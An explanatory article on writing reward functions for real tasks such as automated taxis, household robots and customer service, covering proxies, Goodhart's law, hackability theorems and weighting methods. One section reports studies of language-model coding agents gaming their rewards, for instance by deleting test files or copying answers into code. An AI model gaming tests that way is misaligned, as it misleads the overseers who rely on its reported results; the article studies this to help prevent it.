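# Reward specification for real-world tasks: how to write a reward or cost function for driving, manipulation and service work, and why it is hard

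## Why real tasks do not come with a reward function

Reward specification means writing a function that a computer can use to score how well a machine has done its task. It matters most in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Most researchers in the field never have to write a reward function because, as Roy points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they report results on established benchmarks that already include one. In a real application, someone has to write the function, and a poor choice can make the project fail.

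A passenger asks an automated taxi for an eight-kilometre trip to a railway station. The car gets there in nineteen minutes, two minutes later than the passenger hoped. On the way it brakes sharply for a cyclist and crosses a junction just as the light turns red, and it blocks a bus lane while the passenger gets out. Nobody is harmed, and the passenger catches the train. To write a reward function, a designer has to decide what score this ride should get, and how that score should compare with the scores for a slower, more law-abiding ride and for a taxi that never set out.

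The terms for discussing this are fairly standard. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the taxi's software picks an action in each situation. A *trajectory* is one complete run of the task, here the whole drive from pick-up to drop-off. A *reward function* gives a number for each step of the trajectory, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers:

G(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, where rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

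Here τ is the trajectory, and the reward R at step t depends on the state sₜ, the action aₜ and the state that follows. The notation is essentially that of *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2021). Steps in driving research often last a tenth of a second, so the ride to the station would have 11,400 steps. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return over all the rides the taxi might face. A *cost function* is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the best policy has the smallest total.

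The *true objective* is what the passenger, the operator and the other people affected want from the ride, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as metres of progress along the route. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a high return while failing the true objective. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a cleaning robot scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. The robot can get a high score by tipping the dirt back onto the floor and picking it up again.

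A reward can look reasonable at every step and still favor the wrong behavior when the steps are added up. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example with two cars. One earns +1 for progress on each of four steps and then −1 for a crash, for a return of 3. The other stays parked and earns 0. Any passenger would choose the parked car, but the crash has the higher return, as it also does under most of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues were able to test.

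Other fields use nearly the same concept under other names: costs in motion planning and control theory, utilities in utility theory, fitness in evolutionary algorithms, and objectives in optimisation. The terms differ slightly, since "reward" applies to a single step, "utility" and "fitness" apply to a whole run, and "cost" can apply to either. But the designer's problem hardly changes between fields, because, as Knox and colleagues point out, even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. An engineer who replaces the taxi's learning algorithm with a planner that searches for the lowest-cost route through traffic still has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one sharp brake.

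### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

In a game, the score is part of the rules. Gymnasium, a software library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, includes a toy problem called *Taxi*, in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid must fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of four marked squares. Delivery earns 20 points, an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10, and every other step loses 1, so a delivery in twelve actions has a return of 20 − 11 = 9. Driving into a wall loses one point, the same as any other move. That penalty would be far too small for a real taxi, but it is correct on the grid, where a collision can't damage the wall or frighten the passenger.

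Board games are almost as convenient. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how the Go-playing system AlphaGo learned from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Human rule sets for Go differ in rare cases about who has won, so the developers had to choose a version that gives a computable score for any final position. Video games can require much more design work. For the team game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers wrote the reward as a weighted sum of many signals from the game, with weights proposed by experts on the game. When they based the reward only on wins and losses, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway through.

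Engineers still have to design some rewards for games, but a game supplies a final result that nobody disputes. The Dota researchers could write whatever intermediate rewards they liked and then count wins to find out whether the rewards had helped. Mathewson explains that real tasks differ because "we do not program the world," whereas people built the game environments, including the score.

A drive has no such result, as the ride to the station shows. Most people can tell a folded shirt from a crumpled one at a glance, but a robot has to do it from camera images. In a simulator or a video game, the program has access to the full state of the scene and can check directly whether the task is complete. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) write in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in the real world, scoring the result can be a hard perception problem of its own.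 They mostly avoided this problem in their own projects. To teach a robot to open a door, for instance, they fixed a motion sensor to the door and its handle, which measured the angles directly. A shirt has no obvious place for such a sensor. It may also need to be folded more neatly for a shop than for a drawer.

A customer's complaint poses little perception problem, because the company's software has access to every message and records when the case closes. But a case closes both when the agent has solved the problem and when the customer has given up, and the record may look the same. Whether the company resolved the complaint depends on what the customer thinks of the outcome, and perhaps on whether they buy from the company again some months later.

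*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) examines the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. If the hypothesis is true, a suitable reward exists for the taxi, the shirt and the complaint. Mathewson replies that its existence is little help to a designer, since finding the function that represents a given goal may be intractable.

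### Four difficulties

Knox and colleagues give four reasons why a reward function for driving is hard to find, and they expect the same difficulties in other tasks, especially those in the physical world.

Driving has many *attributes*, or outcomes that count towards the reward. They include progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside the car, from nearby cyclists to the climate. The designer has to find all of these, define each as a quantity, and combine the quantities into one number. Some attributes conflict. For example, a taxi could save two minutes by cornering faster, but the ride would be less comfortable and probably less safe. A reward function fixes every such trade-off in advance, including those its designer never considered, because leaving out an attribute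 in effect gives it a weight of zero.

Those weights also depend on whom one asks. Passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, residents along the route and the wider public all have an interest in a drive. On the ride to the station, the passenger probably welcomed the stop in the bus lane, but the forty people on the bus behind did not. Knox and colleagues note that the weight due to each group will vary between manufacturers, and even for the same car in different places. A car that moves to a city with different driving habits may need a different balance. A designer could write a separate reward function for each setting, or a single function that takes the setting as an input, but somebody must still decide how much each group's interests count. Mathewson sees an ethical question in who writes the reward function and who is affected by the resulting behaviour,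 especially if the two groups do not overlap.

If two engineers each write a reward function for the taxi, we need a way to tell which is better and by how much. Knox and colleagues looked for such a method and found no research on how to measure the fit between a reward function and the interests of the people affected, and no formal account of what practitioners do instead. By their informal account, designers train a policy, watch it, and form an opinion. This conflates flaws in the reward function with training that has not yet succeeded, since either can make a policy drive badly.

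Researchers have since made the most progress on this difficulty. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) proposes a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst, and the coefficient compares that ranking, pair by pair, with the ranking by return. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation that runs from 1 when the rankings agree on every pair to −1 when they disagree on every pair. Suppose a person ranks a completed ride above a parked taxi and a parked taxi above a crash, but the returns are 5, 0 and 3 respectively. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

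A reward function can rank single rides correctly and still favour a bad policy. In another example from Knox, a completed ride has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the order everyone wants. But a policy that completes nine rides in ten and crashes on the other has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so training would favour it over staying parked. The coefficient can expose this fault because it covers mixtures of outcomes as well as single ones, but only if somebody includes the mixtures in the ranking.

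There is some evidence that the measure helps in practice. In the user study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners who could consult it while tuning a reward function produced policies that succeeded more often, and they rated the mental workload 30% lower than that of tuning without it. Someone still has to decide whom to ask, because the bus passengers and the taxi passenger would give different rankings and the coefficient measures agreement with whichever ranking it receives.

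The last of the four difficulties is timing, and it may affect only functions that must give a number at every step. Much of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the passenger arrives or fails to arrive. A reward given only on arrival (a *sparse reward*) leaves the learner to work out which of 11,400 earlier actions contributed to it. Learning algorithms commonly make this worse by discounting later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. At ten steps a second, Knox calculates, a reward 23 seconds away keeps a tenth of its value, and a reward 69 seconds away keeps a thousandth. When the taxi pulls out from the kerb, the reward for reaching the station nineteen minutes later is therefore worth almost nothing.

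The natural remedy for a sparse reward is to add hints along the way, such as a small reward for staying near the centre of the lane. This is called *reward shaping*, and it makes the reward *dense*, meaning that most steps give a signal. Shaping speeds up learning, as the Dota experiment suggests, but it also mixes advice about how to drive with the measurement of how well the drive went. Staying near the centre of the lane is usually good driving, but it is not the taxi passenger's goal, and it may be wrong when there is a cyclist on one side.

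### The order of the work

Knox writes in the slides that "There are no best practices!" and reports a survey that supports this. Of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error, which means writing a candidate, training on it, looking at the behaviour, changing the numbers and starting again. The slides also sketch a more deliberate procedure, which runs roughly as follows once the hints and later stages are included.

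The designer first chooses outcomes, preferably the smallest set that separates better runs from worse ones, and looks for a per-step version of each that adds up to the right total. This is easy for time to the destination, since −1 at every step sums to minus the length of the trip. The designer then combines the outcomes into one number. Knox advises starting with a plain weighted sum and trying hard to make it work, then adjusting the weights until the ranking of outcomes, including risky mixtures of them, matches the designer's own. If the learner makes no progress with that reward, the designer can add hints in a separate function, so that the original total remains available as a measure of success. Before training, which can take days, the designer can spend a few minutes checking the reward on paper, for example by adding up the return of a crash and of a parked car.

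Training begins only then, and afterwards the designer has to check whether the policy has learned to hack the reward. If it has, the designer may have to return to any earlier stage. When Sony's researchers trained a policy to race in the video game Gran Turismo, they rewarded progress around the track. According to their account, quoted by Mathewson, the policy learned to follow a fast enough opponent and collect its progress reward rather than risk a collision by trying to pass. The researchers then added a reward for overtaking.

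## Choosing what to measure, and what happens to what is left out

The designer starts by writing down the people a task affects, the outcomes each of them cares about, and a way to measure each outcome. Part of the list for the ride to the station might look like this:

| Who | Outcome | Possible measurement | Where the two can part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Catching the train | Time of arrival at the drop-off point | The car stops across a busy road from the entrance |
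| Passenger | A comfortable ride | Hardest braking and cornering | Long hesitation at junctions costs nothing |
| Cyclist | Not being hit or frightened | Smallest gap between car and bicycle | A wide gap at high speed is still frightening |
| Bus passengers | No delay | Seconds the taxi stands in the bus lane | A stop just beyond the lane holds up the bus as well |
| Operator | Low running costs | Energy used | Worn tyres and brakes don't count |

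Each entry in the last column is a way to earn reward without producing the outcome. The list could always be extended, for example with noise for residents or delay to the driver behind. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer with someone drafting a contract. Economists say contracts have gaps because a complete one would be impossible or too expensive to write. The same seems to hold for rewards, so a designer should expect some difference between the reward and the true objective and plan for it.

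### Outcomes rather than methods

In their textbook, Russell and Norvig advise designers to reward the outcome they want in the world rather than the behaviour they think will produce it. Knox and colleagues report that Sutton and Barto give the same advice in their standard text on reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows something about good driving should put that knowledge into the learner's starting policy or its first estimates of how much reward each situation leads to.

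The rule exists because a method works only in the situations its designer had in mind. One published driving reward penalised lane changes, which seems sensible on an open road. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalty also discourages a car from moving one lane further away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for collisions would not discourage that move.

The line between methods and outcomes isn't always clear. For a passenger, keeping to the speed limit is a method of avoiding crashes, but a regulator may count it as an outcome in its own right. Good methods usually go together with good results, so it is tempting to reward the method. Knox and colleagues, citing a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, warn that a strong optimiser may then give up a great deal of real performance to gain a little more of the rewarded behaviour.

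An outcome left out of the reward function has a weight of zero. If a taxi's reward function omits delays to bus passengers, the taxi gets no reward for either causing or preventing them. The omission becomes a problem when the missing outcome competes with a measured one for the same time, money or road space. For example, if stopping in the bus lane saves the taxi twenty seconds, its reward rises because of the time saved, and the delay to bus passengers does not reduce it.

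### Two chores and ten hours

Suppose a household robot has ten hours a week for two chores. It spends *a* hours cleaning floors and *b* hours dusting, with a + b = 10. The true value to the household is √a + √b, so each extra hour on a chore adds less than the hour before. A sensor measures how clean the floors are, but nobody measures the dust, so the designer uses √a as a proxy for the true value.

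| Hours on floors | Hours on dusting | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the robot starts with two hours on the floors, raising the proxy also raises the true value at first. Moving an hour from dusting to floors gains about 1/(2√a) and loses about 1/(2√b), and the gain is larger until the split is even, at five hours each. Every further move lowers the true value. At eight hours on the floors, the true value is back where it started, although the proxy has doubled. The last hour moved lowers the true value most, because it removes the only dusting left. The proxy rises by 0.16 and the true value falls by 0.84. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement and could not tell that the true value had started to fall after five hours.

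This pattern is a case of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a taxi. The policy with the best test score probably had some luck in the test, so it will do a little worse on the road (regressional). A relation that holds over the usual range can fail at the extremes, as it does for the floors (extremal). Attentive drivers seldom brake hard, but making a car brake less doesn't make it attentive (causal). A supplier that knows the operator's test route can tune its car to that route (adversarial).

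### When an omission has to become costly

The example of the two chores was chosen to show harm, and with some other formulas the omission does none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which harm is certain. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits the possible combinations of attributes, much as the ten hours limit the chores. A robot is given a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others, and it increases the proxy as far as it can.

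They first prove that if this process settles anywhere, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This may do little harm if the person cares very little about those attributes. Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, complete optimisation takes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer picked for the proxy and whatever algorithm the robot runs. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.) This is the case, for example, when the benefit of adding to any one attribute shrinks towards zero but the resources required do not. The second condition is that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

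The chores example doesn't meet the second condition. Dusting time can't go below zero, so the value to the household never falls below 3.16. If dust made someone in the household seriously ill, the minimum would be far lower, and the same proxy would be dangerous.

The model also allows for remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. With two hours on floors and eight on dusting, the sensitivities are about 0.35 and 0.18. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, and the robot takes resources from the others only to use them on the proxy, then small enough improvements in the proxy also increase utility. So it is right to reward floors at the start. At five hours each, the sensitivities are equal, and somebody has to stop the robot or change the reward. This resembles the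 planned renegotiation of a contract, but it requires a person to check the dust periodically and a robot that works slowly enough for that person to react.

An alternative is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a true gain. But all ten hours are already in use, so a robot that may not reduce dusting can't do more floor cleaning. The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because the designer would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

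### When two reward functions can never disagree

A designer might hope to leave out only details that make no difference. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ that the functions put in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J is the average return of a policy. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher average return under one function never lowers the average return under the other.

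Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (0), while the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Getting the values slightly wrong can also be safe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy does reverse them, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, while the owner values them at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3.

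The safe cases depend on the robot having few options. If it can also act at random, one possible policy cleans the attic half the time, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that omits the kitchen gives these policies 0.5 and 0, but their true values to the owner are 0.5 and 1. The proxy now ranks them in the wrong order, so it has become hackable even though neither reward function has changed.

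Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the average return under one function while lowering it under the other. A policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so a reward function is a direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless two functions point in the same direction or one is constant across policies, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because small changes are still possible among them.

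If the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, some other reward function always gives a different ranking without reversing the true order of any two policies, for instance by treating two of them as equal. An operator choosing between twenty finished driving policies could in principle use a simplified score safely, but a learning algorithm free to adjust its policy in any direction could not.

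Under this standard, a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if it involves behaviour that no learner will ever find. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The theorem shows that almost every real proxy could fail, but experiments are needed to find out how many do.

### Nine flawed proxies

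Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiment, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling a few automated cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave an outcome the wrong weight, some replaced it with a different measure of the same idea, and one measured the right thing over too small an area. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them with a separate function that represented the true objective.

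In the best-known case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true objective includes a short average journey time, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Small neural networks learned to merge smoothly, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the automated car on the slip road and keep it there. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the motorway than waiting to join it, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

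Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in the true reward. In four of these, the drop was a *phase transition*, a sudden change in behaviour once the network passed a certain size. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

The diabetes task shows that the true objective can depend on whom the designer asks. Pan and colleagues used the patient's medical risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true objective, because a poorer patient may want the cheapest plan. In a later experiment on a task from the same source, Laidlaw and others made health the true objective and used saving money on insulin as the proxy. Both teams could report reward hacking, even though each team's true objective was close to the other's proxy.

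Hacking occurred even where the proxy had a clearly positive correlation with the true objective. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true returns over 30 runs of a policy and found a negative correlation in only one case, where speed was the proxy for journey time on the slip road.

### Proxies that fit only familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains how a well-correlated proxy can fail. Designers imagine ordinary behaviour and choose a measurement that works for it. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But they hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so their behaviour doesn't show how the proxy scores a car that does.

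They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is more forgiving than that of Skalse and colleagues, because a mediocre result doesn't count as reward hacking unless it leaves people worse off than before.

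The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure each gain relative to the reference policy and divide it by the spread (the standard deviation σ) of that reward under the reference policy. Then:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy and the reference policy distribute their time over situations and actions. It is zero if they behave alike, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the reference policy rarely does. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the new policy had to differ more from the reference to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the bound is (0.9 − 1.2)/0.8, or about −0.38, and the true reward may have fallen.

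The remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward during training. χ² accounts for both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there. In the diabetes task, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin each time can lead to very different blood sugar levels, and a penalty on the actions alone would not capture that difference.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on three of Pan's tasks, on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and on a chatbot. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

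| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every policy did worse than the reference policy it was supposed to improve on when trained without the penalty, and better when trained with it. In traffic and diabetes, the penalised policies came close to the results of training on the true reward. The pandemic policy gained little. Its proxy omits the political downside of restrictions, and staying close to familiar behaviour doesn't supply that information.

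The results are somewhat optimistic because they use the best penalty strength for each task, and finding it required the true reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that designers don't have the true reward in practice. They also found that the earlier policies still visited some situations the reference policy never reached, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Their method trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. It did better in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual true reward, but it still requires a value for r, and they know of no principled way to choose one.

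### Do more capable systems exploit flaws more?

Pan and colleagues also concluded that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more, a claim other researchers have often repeated. They varied network size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the task, and in separate tests varied training length, action precision and observation quality. Increasing any of these tended to lower the true reward, while the proxy reward rose or stayed about the same. Riverraid was an exception. Its proxy rewarded staying alive with as little shooting as possible, and larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game.

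Researchers returned to the question in 2025 and 2026, mostly with language models that write code or use software tools. Two training experiments support the original finding about longer optimisation. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete, exploitable set of tests. The pass rate on those tests rose to 0.86. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 after about 100 training steps and then fell to 0.12, a rise and fall similar to that in the value of the robot's cleaning. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe behaviour. Training on the visible reward widened the gap between the reward and the hidden measure at every model size from 1.5 to 14 billion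 parameters. They think the models were competent enough at the start to settle on a quick source of reward before finding a safer way to act.

Comparisons between finished models show the opposite trend or no clear trend. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with tests of each separate feature, but withheld tests that combined the features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, though even the strongest had some gap. This is weaker evidence against Pan's trend than it looks, because a model that programs poorly can write features that don't work together, which produces a gap without any exploitation. *EvilGenie* (2025) looked for exploits directly, such as deleted test files and answers copied into the code. It also found that hacking became rarer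 as capability increased, at least among Anthropic's reasoning models.

In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 13 models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an underlying model, though R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons. That seems right, because finished models differ in how their developers trained them, and some developers have probably trained against exactly these exploits.

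The finding that longer training on one flawed reward tends to widen the gap has held up. But whether a more capable model exploits a given flaw more seems to depend on how it was trained. None of these newer tests involved a car or a robot arm.

*SpecBench* also found that the worst gaps grew with the size of the task, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. This happens because the possible interactions between features multiply much faster than the tests of single features. Checking a driving policy one manoeuvre at a time probably has a similar problem.

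### Proxies that are good enough

Many practitioners would reply that they use proxies every day and most of them work, and some evidence supports them. Four of Pan's nine flawed proxies caused no drop in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a single number can rank the options for a particular task perfectly well, and that the danger arises when information is missing and the optimiser can exploit the gap. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but that this relation breaks down once strong optimisation reaches unfamiliar outputs. The cleaning robot does well up to five hours for a similar reason.

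Whether an omission is dangerous therefore depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues in a discussion of accidents. Suppose the taxi's reward function leaves out tyre wear and the fear a cyclist feels when a car passes too close. The reward for a comfortable ride already limits tyre wear, because it discourages hard braking and fast cornering. At worst, the operator has to buy new tyres early. Passing close to a cyclist, however, saves time, so the reward for a quick trip encourages it, and the worst result is a death. The car can also pass closer than almost any human driver would, which is outside the range of behaviour the designer had in mind.

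The operator also has to decide how far training goes before somebody checks the outcomes left out of the reward. An outcome that is impractical to measure at every step may still be measurable occasionally. The operator can't ask every cyclist about every pass, but it can ask a few hundred of them after each new version of the policy, and stop training on the current reward if the answers get worse while the return keeps rising.

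## Combining several outcomes into one number

Once the designer has a list of outcomes and a way to measure each, the usual next step is a weighted sum. For the taxi it might be

R = w₁ × progress − w₂ × fines − w₃ × jerk − w₄ × injuries

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which a passenger feels as a lurch. The four quantities are measured in metres, dollars, metres per second cubed and people hurt, so they have no common scale. The weights therefore set exchange rates between them. For example, w₁ and w₃ together determine how many metres of progress make up for a lurch.

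When a reward adds its terms without weights, the units determine how much each term counts. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed do this. An eight-kilometre ride earns 8,000 points if the program counts metres and 8 if it counts kilometres, so a collision penalty of 100 is a small deduction in metres but outweighs the whole ride in kilometres. Designers who do use weights often tune them by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues note that these designers have little intuition to guide them and that the best weights may change with the manoeuvre.

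### Progress, law and comfort

Knox and colleagues tried to define three attributes of a driving reward and had difficulty with each before setting the weights.

Even progress, which looks like the easiest outcome to measure, is hard to measure well. At each step, the taxi earns the distance by which it has shortened the remaining route, divided by the length of the whole route, so a completed ride earns exactly 1. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, and another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, as would most people trying to catch a train. No choice of w₁ can separate the two services, because the progress measure itself gives them the same average. A reward for arrival alone would separate them, but it would treat a drop-off a hundred metres short of the station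 the same as one on a motorway. The reward should reflect the value to the passenger of being at a given place, which depends on their plans. For example, a passenger on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or only want a snack.

Legal penalties, the obvious measure of lawbreaking, are hard to reduce to one number because they include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, which again have no common unit. They also leave out the burden on the police and the courts, and an offence that nobody notices carries no penalty. If the designer adds the harm that the law exists to prevent, the reward may count a collision twice.

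Passenger experience is hard even to define. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The driver has seen the hazard and the car is safe, but the passenger doesn't know that and is briefly afraid. A limit on deceleration wouldn't necessarily capture this fear. Surveys might, though people report their experience unreliably and may not want a questionnaire after every ride. Repeat bookings are perhaps better evidence, but they come weeks later. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, the main industry standard for comfort concerns vibration of the spine and depends on the passenger's age and height. Nine of the papers they reviewed left comfort out.

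### Pricing everything in money

If every attribute were measured in dollars, the designer could add them without weights. Knox and colleagues suggest a reward equal to the expected change in net profit across everyone the drive affects, with prices based on what people would pay for each outcome.

Some of these prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value for preventing one death, which the department updates for inflation and income. The value was $11.6 million for 2020 and is $14.2 million for 2025, the latest year available. It adds up the value of many small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. Caltrans, California's transport department,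 lists a federal value of $21.80 an hour for time spent on local personal travel.

At these prices, the taxi's two-minute delay costs 73 cents. Driving faster to avoid the delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than about one death per 20 million rides. Stopping in the bus lane is not worthwhile if it saves the taxi passenger twenty seconds and holds up forty people on the bus for as long, because the gain is 12 cents and the loss is $4.84.

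The method lets people see and argue about the trade-offs, but it needs a price for every outcome. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, a 2020 paper on risk in automated driving, explains that this kind of analysis multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, and can weigh the result against the cost of prevention only if lives and money can be converted into each other. Small harms may be no easier to price than deaths. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and others, who say it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". Willingness to pay also depends on income, and higher real incomes explain part of the rise in the department's figure from $9.1 million in 2012. A total across everyone affected also doesn't show who gains and who loses.

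### Limits with a multiplier

A designer who can't price hard braking may still be able to say how much of it is acceptable. This turns the attribute into a constraint: minimise the average journey time T, provided that the average number of hard brakes B stays at or below a limit d. A common way to train under such a limit is to maximise

−T − λ(B − d)

and to adjust the multiplier λ during training. While the policy brakes too often, the algorithm raises λ, and when the policy is within the limit, it lowers λ again, though never below zero.

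Suppose a brisk policy takes 17 minutes with 2 hard brakes per ride, a steady one takes 19 minutes with 0.4, and the limit is 0.5 hard brakes per ride. The brisk policy scores better when the multiplier λ is zero, but the steady policy scores better once λ exceeds 1.25 minutes per hard brake. The multiplier is still a weight, but the algorithm finds it, so the designer only has to choose a limit in units they understand.

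Because the limit applies to an average, individual rides can exceed it. With these two policies, the fastest way to satisfy the limit is to drive briskly on one ride in sixteen, and the passenger on that ride gets two hard brakes. The taxi also gains nothing by braking hard less often than the limit allows. If no policy can meet the limit, perhaps because the city's traffic is too erratic, λ keeps rising and the designer still doesn't know which failure is least bad.

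### Strict priorities

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, start from the case where every option is bad. They worked at nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars, and used the method in its vehicles. A *rule* is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule r′ that x violates less:

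r(x) > r(y) implies r′(x) < r′(y) for some r′ ranked above r

If a car can't stop in time for an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double line, it crosses, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line. No number of line crossings could outweigh a collision, so nobody has to decide how many crossings are as bad as one collision.

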